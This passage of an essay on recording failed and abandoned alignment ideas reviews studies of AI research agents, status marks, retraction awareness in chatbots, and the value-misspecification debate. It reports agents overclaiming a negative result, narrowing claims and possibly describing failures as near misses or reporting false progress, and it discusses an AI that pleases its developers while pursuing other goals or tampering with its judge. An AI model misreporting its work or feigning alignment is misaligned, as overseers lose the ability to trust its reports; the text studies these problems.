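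The experiment can't isolate the value of the failures either. On the shuffled-table task, the agent with the record had 22 files totalling 5,887 lines, while the other had a 134-line write-up and a few configuration files. The longer record also included rules of thumb, partial successes and estimates of how well various methods could do.

### A short record after each failure

Wang (2026) tested a much smaller record in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. After an agent fails, a second agent reads what it left behind and writes a short structured note on what went wrong and what to try instead. A fresh agent then attempts the task with that note.

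The tasks came from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis problems taken from published research. Wang used the 38 tasks that a program can grade automatically and reported the results as percentages, which can be converted to the number of tasks solved.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved (of 38) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 12 | 31.6% |
| Nothing (second attempt by a fresh agent) | 12 | 31.6% |
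| A note on one failed attempt | 14 | 36.8% |
| Raw code and errors over three rounds | 17 | 44.7% |
| A note on three failed attempts | 18 | 47.4% |

The agent completed two more tasks with a single note than without one. Even if the results differed on only those two tasks, both would favour the note by chance one time in four. The note on three failures beat the raw error messages by only one task, and the agent that used it had an extra attempt.

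The paper's claim that the notes use fewer tokens applies only to the text passed to the next agent. The note on three failures took 795 tokens, against 1,109 for the raw material. The typical total, including writing the note and the extra attempt, was about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000. A note would have to be used several times to justify the extra tokens.

One example does show how a note can help. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of a neural network, and each ran out of time. It saw the error messages but kept changing the network's size and training settings. The note described all three attempts as the same failure, a method too slow for the available processor, and suggested fitting a simple linear formula instead. The next agent did that and passed. The error messages had contained the same information, but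 nobody had drawn the general conclusion from them.

### Are failures more useful than successes?

Wang also compared records of failures with records of successes. The agents had to simulate a recently published pair of equations for waves that interact with a current. In earlier experiments on these equations and simpler related ones, agents had produced 58 records, 15 of successes and 43 of failures. New agents then tried three problems. They solved none without records, one with the records of successes, and all three with the records of failures. Adding the records of successes to those of failures made no difference.

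This may be because a method that works on one set of equations often fails on a similar set. An agent is more likely to reuse a method after seeing a record of its success, but it can learn from a record of failure where the method stops working.

But the failure records also included what had worked. In one problem, a steep front of water meets a solitary wave, and the simulation needs artificial smoothing to stay stable. One failure record gave an amount of smoothing that had worked on an identical starting front. Wang acknowledges that without this number, the agent would have known what to avoid but not what to use. There were also nearly three times as many failure records, and each result comes from one agent with up to three tries.

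The results are also in doubt because the automatic marking may have rejected a correct answer. One problem asked whether a certain solitary wave remains stable after a small disturbance. The agent with only the success records concluded that the wave breaks up. It failed because the marking program required a single dominant wave at the end.

In a further test, agents used the records from these equations to work on a different system. They solved two of four problems, while agents without records solved none. Agents with records made for the new system solved three. On one problem, the old records led the agent to a method that smooths out errors in the first system but amplifies them in the second. Agents without records also failed that problem, so the bad advice didn't reduce the number of problems solved. It still shows why a record should state the scope of a failure and of any remedy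 it recommends.

### What agents do with their own failures

Researchers controlled how the records were made in the experiments above. If agents do more of the research, they will also write more of the records, so it matters whether they can tell what a failed experiment shows.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

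For one paper, the agent had to design a detector that warns when new data makes a certain kind of model less accurate. It considered six approaches, tested them mostly on artificial changes to the data, and had rejected all six within 14 hours. It still had about 110 hours left but never tried anything fundamentally different. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not exist, an argument the reviewer compared to a "proof by example".

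This failure record is too broad. The agent had learned only that six ideas didn't work in small tests. If later agents had read its paper and believed it, they might have given up on the whole question.

The other question was whether people can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. When results were disappointing, it narrowed its claims instead of looking for a stronger test. One of the original authors observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

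Both agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer that was meant to judge the paper as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They rarely started a new agent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, though that might have been a good way to get a fresh idea.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried to make the agents learn from earlier failures. Trial runs had shown that agents committed to an approach too early, so the researchers set a minimum exploration period, which a second agent could waive. Before the main runs, they also gave the trial logs to another model, Claude Fable 5, and asked it to improve the agents' instructions and tools. Fable 5 gave too much weight to single runs, and its changes didn't address the main problems. The agents still committed too early in the main runs. The paper also cites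 a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on what they had learned from a complex board game, yet played no better after 30 attempts.

The study didn't test a well-made failure record, since no group of agents had one. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards claiming a negative result. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the problem isn't limited to one system. The study suggests that people should check the conclusions in an agent's failure report before other agents rely on it.

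### When agents repeat published work

An agent may also repeat other people's work without realising it or saying so. The human reviewer of the detector paper thought it had no original positive contribution. He wrote that part of it was exactly what one earlier group had done, and that it covered a fraction of what another had. The AI reviewer had already described the work as off-the-shelf and largely a confirmation of what people believed, but the agent submitted the paper anyway.

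Both agents cited fewer references than the human authors did, with 36 against 69 for the detector paper and 16 against 52 for the personality paper. A short reference list makes repetition harder for a reader to spot, as missing citations do in medical trials. It doesn't prove that an agent missed anything, and the agents' literature reviews impressed the original authors. The personality paper scored higher on originality, at 3 out of 4, and contained a minor result that interested its reviewer. Two papers are far too few to show how often agents repeat published ideas.

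In these cases, a search would probably have found the earlier work, because it was published. Abandoned alignment ideas are harder to check, because a search may find only an old forum proposal that still sounds promising. Even an agent that searches carefully and cites the proposal could revive the idea without knowing why people dropped it.

### Agents that do alignment research

Agents have already done well on some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on all ten. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between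 the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

In the study, agents that started from ideas supplied by human researchers did no better than the others, which could mean that agents don't need much guidance on such problems. Those were ideas to try, though, and a list of ideas that had already failed might have a different effect. The agents tested one method after another, so they presumably learned from their own failures, but it is unknown how much they would have gained from a record of failures by others.

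In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They also outperformed human researchers. The news site NeuronFeed reports that nine agents shared a forum and were given different starting instructions to stop them all settling on the same solution. If that is right, they could have warned one another about dead ends, but only a comparison with agents that had no forum would show whether this helped. The different instructions address the problem seen in the GPU task, where an agent given a good suggestion stopped looking for a better one.

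Both Anthropic studies used problems with a measurable result, as does much of the empirical work described earlier. An agent trying a new sparse autoencoder can run the harmful-intent test and compare its score with the published one, so a record of past failures would probably help it start faster. The score could also show if the record was wrong or out of date.

Conceptual proposals offer no such correction. In the GPU task, the agent without the record learned within minutes that its unusual idea worked, but an agent that finds a new way around a counterexample to a scheme for honest AI gets no score. It has to persuade somebody, perhaps an AI reviewer that has read the same record and thinks the question is settled. A misleading record could therefore do more damage in conceptual work than it did on RE-Bench, although nobody has tested this.

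Costs also differ between agents and human teams. In the earlier example for human teams, a record did more harm than good once about 15% of its verdicts were wrong, even if writing it cost nothing. If agents can make the same attempt for a tenth of the cost, that limit falls to about 1.5%. It is then often better to let an agent retry a doubtful idea than to trust an old verdict.

This assumes that the result is also easy to check. An agent may be able to write a conceptual proposal for a few dollars, but an expert may need several days to judge it. The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 mostly familiar proposals, and agents could produce thousands. Wang required each agent to accept or reject every relevant record and give a reason. If agents had to do the same with known counterexamples before submitting a proposal, experts might have far fewer familiar ideas to read. Experts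 would still have to check an agent's reasons whenever it claimed that a counterexample didn't apply, because those are the cases where a good new idea is hardest to tell from a misunderstood old one.

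## How should a dropped idea be written down and marked?

Liu et al. and Wang both gave AI agents records of past failures, but they used quite different formats. They did not design these formats for alignment research, and both would need additions to hold a useful entry on an alignment idea such as impact measures. They are still a good starting point, because each requires the writer to separate what happened from what a successor should do about it.

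Most people, however, will come across a dropped idea in the original post or paper and never look up a record of it, so it also matters how the old text is marked and whether readers notice.

### Dead ends in a project's history

Liu and colleagues store a project's history as a tree of questions, experiments, decisions, changes of direction and dead ends. The entry for a dead end has three main fields: the hypothesis, the failure mode (what happened instead) and the lesson for later researchers. It also has a date and a provenance tag, which shows whether the entry came from the researcher or an AI assistant. A suggestion from the assistant keeps its tag until the researcher confirms it.

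The team kept such a tree for its own project, and one of the dead ends in it concerns failure records. Agents had become worse at answering questions about past failures after the team added other material to the records. The team hypothesized that removing surplus code would bring accuracy back to about 80%. It cut the code directory to roughly a third of its size, but accuracy stayed at 57.5%. The team recorded the lesson that even about 200 lines of extra structured text can stop an agent from finding the failures.

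An outsider can understand this entry in a minute and learn a useful lesson, that failures are easy to bury. But the lesson is broader than the evidence, which comes from one project. The entry has no field for where the lesson applies, so a reader with a stronger model can't tell whether to expect the same problem. It also has no pointer to the underlying results, although the team's example entry for an experiment has one.

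### Wang's fixed categories

Part of Wang's record is free text covering what the agent tried, what it observed, why the attempt failed and what to try instead. Five more fields classify the failure, and the writer has to fill in each one from a fixed list.

| Field | What it describes | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | What kind of thing went wrong | Implementation, communication or method (in the work on equations, also hypothesis or measurement) |
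| Scope | How widely the failure applies | Local, bound to a regime (a particular range of conditions), or general |
| Degree | What sort of failure it was | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, artifact-driven or overclaimed |
| Recommended action | What to do next | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
| Risk | How much harm the failure could do | Low (omission), medium (drift) or high (false progress) |

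The layer matters most to someone deciding whether to try again, since a bug in the code is little evidence against the method. Wang doesn't define the risk levels beyond their names. Presumably they describe what could happen if a later agent overlooked the failure. The agent might leave something out, drift from the question, or mistake a bad result for progress.

Wang's records show why scope needs its own field. One record gave a range of artificial smoothing that was safe for simulating smooth waves, but simulating a steep front needed smoothing about 13 orders of magnitude stronger. An agent later working on a steep front read the records for both cases and explicitly rejected the earlier range. An agent that had seen only the range, without its scope, could easily have used it for a steep front.

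Fixed categories make it harder to write a vague account in which everything nearly worked. They also let someone search a large collection for every failure bound to a particular regime. But the writer must choose a category even when nobody knows which one applies. Soares was unsure whether MIRI's 2017 programme had failed because of its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In Wang's terms, the first would be an implementation failure and the last a hypothesis failure, and these call for opposite actions. The list has no value for "unknown", so a record of that programme would have to include a diagnosis that Soares declined to give.

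### Why somebody else writes the record

In Wang's system, a separate agent called the curator fills in the record, partly because an agent that has just failed may describe its attempt as a near miss, while the curator works from files that can no longer change.

Rewards are the other reason Wang has one agent do the task and another document failures. If developers reward a single agent for both, they weaken its incentive to succeed. If they reward it only for success, it may report progress that isn't real.

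Having a separate curator record agents' failures is a sensible precaution. The agent that rejected six designs for a detector and then argued that no such detector could exist needed one. But Wang never compared curated records with records that agents wrote about their own failures, so nobody knows how much the separation helps. In the tests on data analysis problems, the curator ran on the same model as the agents, so it may well have shared some of their blind spots.

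A curator of human research has a harder job, because the reasons for leaving a research agenda may exist only in a few people's memories, whereas a failed program leaves behind its code and error messages. The curator would have to interview those people and could misunderstand them, as the Alignment Research Center may have misunderstood one of the entries in its contest. An outsider should probably draft the record and the original researcher comment on it, with any disagreement left visible. The draft would also need a provenance tag so that readers know whether the researcher approved it.

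Liu and colleagues instead have an assistant write the record automatically from its conversations with the researcher. This takes the researcher almost no time, which removes the main reason records go unwritten. However, one of the rules would be dangerous in alignment. The assistant looks for signs that the researcher considers an observation settled, and it counts a change of subject as one if the researcher leaves no question open and doesn't return to the observation within five turns. Alignment researchers often leave an idea because something else came up, so this rule could record an abandoned idea as an established finding.

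The team's tool for converting published papers has a related flaw. Its instructions require at least one dead end in every record but also forbid inventing results, so the tool can't follow both when a paper mentions no failures.

### What an alignment record needs as well

The record of a dropped alignment idea should name the assumption that failed. Debate between AI systems, for example, relied on the assumption that an honest debater with limited computing power can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. After Barnes and Christiano identified this assumption, other theorists could look for a protocol that works without it.

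The record should also list the models tested, which matters for a result as old as Redwood's on its injury classifier. A record of a theoretical result should instead state the conditions under which the proof or counterexample holds. For instance, the plain unreachability penalty fails whichever baseline the designer picks, while other faults in impact measures depend on the baseline.

The record also needs to state what would reopen the question, specifically enough that someone can check whether it has happened. A condition such as "better interpretability tools" is too vague. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it might return to researching sparse autoencoders (SAEs) if it saw significant progress on the core problems, which is honest but leaves a lot of room for judgement. A score to beat on a named test is much easier to check. Where no test exists, the writer can at least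 describe the argument or example that would change their mind.

Finally, the curator needs to record how the idea ended. Both formats are designed for ideas that somebody tried without success, so neither has a natural place for an agenda whose researchers ran out of money or moved to a more urgent problem. If a curator records such an agenda as a dead end, readers will assume that the idea failed. "Abandoned, never tested" is an acceptable entry, and it may be the most accurate one available for much of alignment's history.

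All this makes the record longer, which is a problem if extra text hides failures. But Wang's record of one failed attempt took only 296 tokens, or about 200 words, so there is room for several more lines. Background material can go in a separate file.

### The same result recorded twice

The harmful-intent test of SAEs shows how much the scope matters. A curator who had read the DeepMind team's report could have written either column below.

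| Field | Too broad | Correctly scoped |
|---|---|---|
| What was tried | Using SAEs to understand language models | Detecting harmful requests with a classifier built from a few SAE latents |
| Observation | A simple baseline did better | The classifier did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar ones |
| Layer | Method | Undetermined: the SAEs may have missed concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts |
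| Scope | General | Detecting a concept that people can name and label |
| Degree | Contradicted | Contradicted, but only for the prediction of better generalisation |
| Failed assumption | SAEs find a model's concepts | A few SAE latents give a classifier that generalises better than one using all the activations |
| Models tested | Language models | Gemma 2 9B, with similar results on Llama-3.1-8B in a broader set of tasks |
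| Recommended action | Abandon the route | Use a linear probe for this kind of task |
| Risk | Omission | False progress, because a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are |
| What would reopen it | Nothing stated | An SAE classifier that matches a well-tuned linear probe on the same unfamiliar prompts |

An engineer who wants to filter harmful requests would choose a linear probe after reading either version, so the broad record does no harm in that case and is quicker to read.

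Suppose an auditor is looking for a hidden goal in a model and has no idea what the goal might be. If they followed the broad record, they would avoid SAEs and use a simple baseline instead. But that baseline isn't available, because nobody can train a probe to detect a goal they can't describe. With the scoped record, the auditor can see that the test concerned a different kind of problem. They might then try SAEs alongside a search of the training data, without assuming that either will work.

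A student who thinks they can fix the missing concepts would probably pick another project after reading the broad record. After reading the scoped one, they could train their improved SAE, run the test and compare it with a competent linear probe. If the new SAE still lost by a wide margin, they would learn that quickly and could add a line to the record.

The observation in the broad column is true, since a simple baseline did better. A curator checking each statement against the report might therefore approve most of the record. The word "general", the missing conditions and the unsupported recommendation make the record misleading, so a second person should check those fields first.

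### Marks that authors put on their own work

A status mark is a label on a text that shows whether its author or the field still stands by it. Authors can add one in a minute, and they know better than anyone which parts they no longer believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has marked two of his early works as outdated: *Creating Friendly AI*, an early attempt to design a safe AI, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

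Marking an idea "outdated" is better than leaving it unmarked, but the label could mean that the aim was wrong, that the proposed mechanism wouldn't work, or that the author now has a better way of explaining the same idea. The difference matters particularly for *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, because a reader could easily think it describes a good aim for an AI but reject its account of how to build one.

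Nanda's draft *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* has a more detailed mark. The status line at the top is "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date", which should tell readers who start at the beginning that the draft is not a current guide. However, later in the first pages, Nanda gives his "epistemic status" (how confident he is) as "My best guess" and writes that the post is for people who want to know what alignment researchers are doing "today". He evidently added the warning later and left the text as it was.

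The word "abandoned" refers to the draft, which Nanda stopped writing, not to the research it describes. A person skimming for the status of debate or amplification might still think those approaches had been abandoned, and a program that collects status marks automatically would be even more likely to make that mistake.

The draft's summary of debate could mislead readers who see it without its warning. Nanda writes that if the debaters are evenly matched and true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, we can expect the winner to give the right answer. This fairly summarizes the 2018 hope, but it doesn't mention that a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Nanda allows people to do whatever they want with the draft, so anyone may paste that paragraph into a reading list without the warning at the top of the original document.

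Some authors may also never mark their dropped ideas. Those who have left the field may never look at their old posts again, and a few would rather not draw attention to a proposal that failed. Other people have to mark those texts.

### LessWrong's annual review

Each year, LessWrong users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review the nominated ones and then vote on them. Authors can review their own posts. The delay, usually a year or more, lets some of the initial excitement fade and gives people time to try an idea or find a counterexample.

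The written reviews can mark a post's status well. A review can explain that a definition has proved useful but the prediction built on it has not, or that the author would now defend only a weaker version. It appears under the original post, where later readers have a reasonable chance of finding it. Reviews can also lower a post's standing if people who once liked it explain what they now think is wrong.

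A high vote is harder to interpret because people vote for posts for different reasons. Someone might rank a post on quantilizers highly because it states a clear guarantee, even if they doubt that anyone should build a quantilizer. Others might vote for a mistaken argument because refuting it taught the field something. The voters are regular readers of the site, who have often learned from the same posts and may share the same errors. A high vote shows that many of them still valued the post a year later, which is modest evidence that its claims held up, but much weaker evidence than a successful prediction or an independent test.

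The review has two further limits as a way of marking failures. Users have to nominate a post first, and they are unlikely to nominate a forgotten proposal, so most abandoned ideas are never reviewed. Each year's posts are also reviewed only once. The main flaw in debate took about two years to appear in public, and by then the review of 2018 posts would already have happened.

### Do human readers notice marks?

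Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers notice a status mark. The closest evidence is about retractions, where a journal withdraws a published paper and issues a notice. A retraction is much more formal than a line at the top of a forum post, and medical researchers have strong reasons to pay attention to one.

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined how biomedical papers cite retracted work. The study started from 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and found 13,252 passages that cited one of them after the calendar year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Retracted papers were cited in much the same parts of an article as before their retraction, which suggests that researchers mostly kept using them in the same way.

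Hsiao and Schneider looked only at the sentence or table cell containing the citation, so the 5.4% doesn't show how many citing researchers knew about the retraction. An author could have discussed it elsewhere, or known about it and not mentioned it. But the effect on the next reader is similar, because they see an ordinary citation and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Citations are much more likely to acknowledge a retraction when the paper is notorious. In earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, 47.5% of the citations of two retracted Covid-19 papers acknowledged the retraction. For Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, the share was 38.2% from 2005 to 2010, after a partial retraction, and 71.7% from 2011 to 2018, after the full one. The full retraction probably helped, as did years of press coverage. Few dropped alignment ideas will be as well known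 as that paper, so the rate for ordinary retracted papers is more relevant.

A claim can also lose its mark as later papers repeat it. One study that Hsiao and Schneider cite found 35 papers that described a single retracted paper's methods or results, and 161 papers that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so their readers couldn't have found the retraction notice by checking every reference.

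A retraction notice is often missing from the copy people read. According to the Illinois News Bureau, a paper may be on several websites, not all of which show the retraction, and many databases have incomplete information about retractions. Schneider told the bureau that about 10% of notices don't give a reason and others are vague. A researcher who sees such a notice can't tell whether the problem affects the result they wanted to use.

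### Do AI readers notice them?

An AI system can identify a retracted paper by recalling the retraction from training, seeing a mark in the text it is given, or looking the paper up. Most published tests concern recall from training.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 217 studies that had attracted a lot of attention online. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections or other known problems. The researchers gave the model the title and abstract of each study and asked it 30 times to judge the research quality. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes or otherwise positively about two-thirds of the time.

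The researchers had removed wording such as "Retraction of" from the titles, so they were testing whether the model would remember a retraction and mention it without being asked. These figures therefore don't show that the model ignores marks it can see. Some of the retractions may also have come too late to be in its training data.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) dealt with both problems by asking the models directly and using only papers retracted before October 2023. Three models without internet access each judged 161 well-known papers.

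| Model | Retracted papers recognised (of 161) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 12% |

The models had retained some information about retractions, since they wrongly called sound papers retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. They also tended to identify the same retracted papers. But when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3, for example, attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, whereas the journal's notice concerned how the paper had described its materials, measurements and data processing, along with doubts about the electrical data.

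An alignment researcher who asks such a model about an old idea could therefore hear that it failed and get a plausible but invented explanation. This might be worse than no answer, because the researcher would find that the invented reason didn't apply to their own version and carry on.

The instruction to answer from the title and abstract may have lowered the scores. In many of their wrong answers, the models explained that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction. A model that took the instruction literally would not have searched its memory for one. Still, people who ask an AI system to summarise an old post are in effect giving it much the same instruction.

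Thelwall found the only evidence here on visible marks by accident, in the same study. Three papers in a comparison set of supposedly sound articles turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers. In the ninth, DeepSeek R1 wrote that the title and abstract gave no indication of one. Three papers are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result is far above 12–18%, probably because the mark was in the text the models were given.

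Chatbots can also mistake sound papers for retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthesia researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 were papers of his that still stood, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other Boldts' papers. At those rates, at least a quarter of the Joachim Boldt papers that a typical chatbot flagged would have been sound.

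The chatbots seem to have judged papers partly by the author's reputation. A research agenda's reputation could easily have a similar effect. If most of what a model has read about SAEs or debate is critical, it may dismiss a new version to which the criticism doesn't apply.

None of these tests covers the strongest models now available, which can often search the web for a notice. They may not do so without a reminder, so a reader who depends on them should ask about an idea's current status and request a source.

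### Where a mark has to sit

A mark survives copying only if it is part of the text. Tags, coloured banners and comments under a post disappear when somebody copies the post into a document or a program extracts the words. The title is the best single place for the mark, since it usually stays with the text and appears in search results and reference lists. Thelwall's accidental test was small, but it also supports this.

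A few words in a post's title can show how the idea ended, for example "superseded in 2021" or "abandoned, not tested". A single word like "RETRACTED" would be wrong for most dropped ideas. The first sentence of the post can give the scope of the failure, which won't fit in the title, and link to the full record.

People and search tools often extract a single paragraph, as with the summary of debate in Nanda's draft, so the writer has to put the correction next to the claim. One more sentence would have been enough in the draft: "In 2020, Barnes and Christiano showed that this can fail when neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument." This sentence makes sense without the rest of the document and identifies both the claim that failed and who showed it.

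It is much less clear what would make a model learn during training that an idea was dropped. Models learn from many copies of a text, some made before the mark was added, and from other people's descriptions of it. The models in Thelwall's main test missed most of the retractions, even though the retracted papers were famous. Putting the claim and its correction in the same sentence should make it harder for a model to learn one without the other, though none of these studies tested this. People writing newer posts could help by repeating the correction whenever they describe the old idea. For anything important, it is safer to have the AI system look up the current record than to rely on its memory.

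The record should list every name the idea has had, so that someone who searches for "externalised reasoning oversight" finds the later work on chain of thought monitoring, and someone who searches for CIRL finds assistance games.

Readers are likely to believe a mark in a title, so a wrong one could put many of them off a good idea. Authors should be free to mark their own posts. If an author has left the site, its moderators could add a mark, as long as they sign and date it, link to the evidence, and remove it if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

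## How can one judge whether an old alignment argument has held up?

Old arguments are harder to judge than old experiments, because nobody can rerun them. An author may have made the same argument in several versions over ten years, and critics may have answered a version the author never held. By the time events bear on the question, each side may remember the argument in the form that suits it. A grader can avoid some of this by working in a fixed order:

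1. Quote the original claim, with its date, from a text written before anyone knew the outcome.
2. List the premises the claim needs, including any the author left unstated.
3. Write down what each premise predicted, or note that it predicted nothing.
4. Compare each prediction with what happened.
5. Record what each side now concedes.

People tend to skip the third step, though it is hard to give anyone credit without it. In a published chat, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3's abilities counted in favour of a rival view of AI progress. Yudkowsky conceded that they were some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky himself had predicted between 2008 and 2015.

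The procedure is easiest to assess when applied to an argument that people still dispute, such as the claim that human values are too complex to specify to a machine.

### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone in a wheelchair wants to use it to rescue their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so they identify her from a photograph and specify that she end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

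Each correction excludes one bad outcome and leaves countless others possible. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that a full description of someone's judgements would be finite but not necessarily short.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it has to match what people mean by happiness. One way to fail is "perverse instantiation", which the EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying a goal in ways contrary to the programmers' intentions. For example, an AI told to make people smile might act directly on their facial muscles. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom argues that the AI would know what we meant, but its goal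 would be to make us smile rather than to do what we meant.

As an argument that alignment is hard, this needs at least four premises:

- No short rule captures what people value.
- Nobody will have a usable judge of human values before AI becomes dangerous.
- A machine can understand human values without acting on them.
- A powerful machine whose goal is slightly wrong will do great harm.

The premise about having a judge in time is a reconstruction. The argument needs it because a programmer with such a judge could consult it instead of writing a rule.

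### Barnett's challenge

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished an AI that understands human values from a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that understands human values might still lie about the answer or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to being such a function, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended, not just what they literally said.

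He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had expected it to be hard both to write down a function as good as an average person's judgement and to get an AI to care about maximising it. If the first task had turned out easier than they expected, he thought they should now be somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

All three replied in the comments on Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a person would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. He compared an AI's knowledge of values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but would not solve the main problem. Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that a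 machine that understands its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as intended.

Bensinger argued that understanding should come more easily than caring because false beliefs lead an AI to make bad predictions, which training corrects. An AI that doesn't value human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics or economics, so nothing corrects it automatically. Another commenter objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training as directly as they penalise bad predictions. The reply was that such penalties may not change the AI's goals. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its developers will help, would get the same score as one that shares their aims.

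### Does a good judge make the target easier to hit?

Part of the disagreement is about how much information it takes to give a machine the right goal. One commenter argued that it depends on how complex the goal is relative to what the system already knows. Suppose a full description of human values would take a million bits. If the system has already learned a million concepts and "what people value" is one of them, picking it out takes only about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million.

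Barnett accepted a summary of his position that was roughly that the instruction "ask GPT what is good" is now a short program. A sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions.

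Both sides have a point. A short pointer to a concept is useful only if it picks out the right one, and "what people value" is close to other concepts, such as "what people say when asked" and "what earns a high rating". Ordinary training data may not distinguish between them. The Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge was about the same difficulty.

Barnett thought it more likely than not that developers could use a model's judgements of outcomes as the reward for training another AI, provided they also solved inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. Daniel Kokotajlo asked which objective that would be. The system might learn to produce outcomes that the judge classifies as good, outcomes that the judge would classify as good if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that are good for people. A system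 able to tamper with the judge would act differently depending on which of these it had learned. Kokotajlo said that getting the system to keep the right objective in unfamiliar situations sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem".

### Which reading do the old texts support?

MIRI's defenders have good textual evidence that MIRI always separated understanding from caring. Besides Bostrom's smiling example and Soares's abstract, they can cite a passage in MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, stating that it isn't enough for a system to be smart enough to work out the intended goals. An essay in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) describes the central problem as constructing superintelligences that "want" good outcomes. All of this predates language models that could answer ethical questions, so it can't be hindsight.

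But Barnett found passages that treat specifying the goal as a separate difficulty. The same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. He called the story fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

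Barnett also relies on a page from Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed. The page describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value, and says that this "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett takes the "problem" to be an important part of alignment, but it could equally be only the problem of identifying values, which the passage is about. The ideal function is also a far higher standard than GPT-4 meets when it answers questions in English.

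The agenda is also awkward for Barnett because it recommends that machines learn values from training data, much as they learn to recognise cats, so its writers can't have thought that only hand-written rules were possible. Some people had read the complexity argument in this modest way for years. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) described the argument as an answer to laymen who suggest Asimov's Laws or "make everyone happy", and thought AI researchers should mostly know it already.

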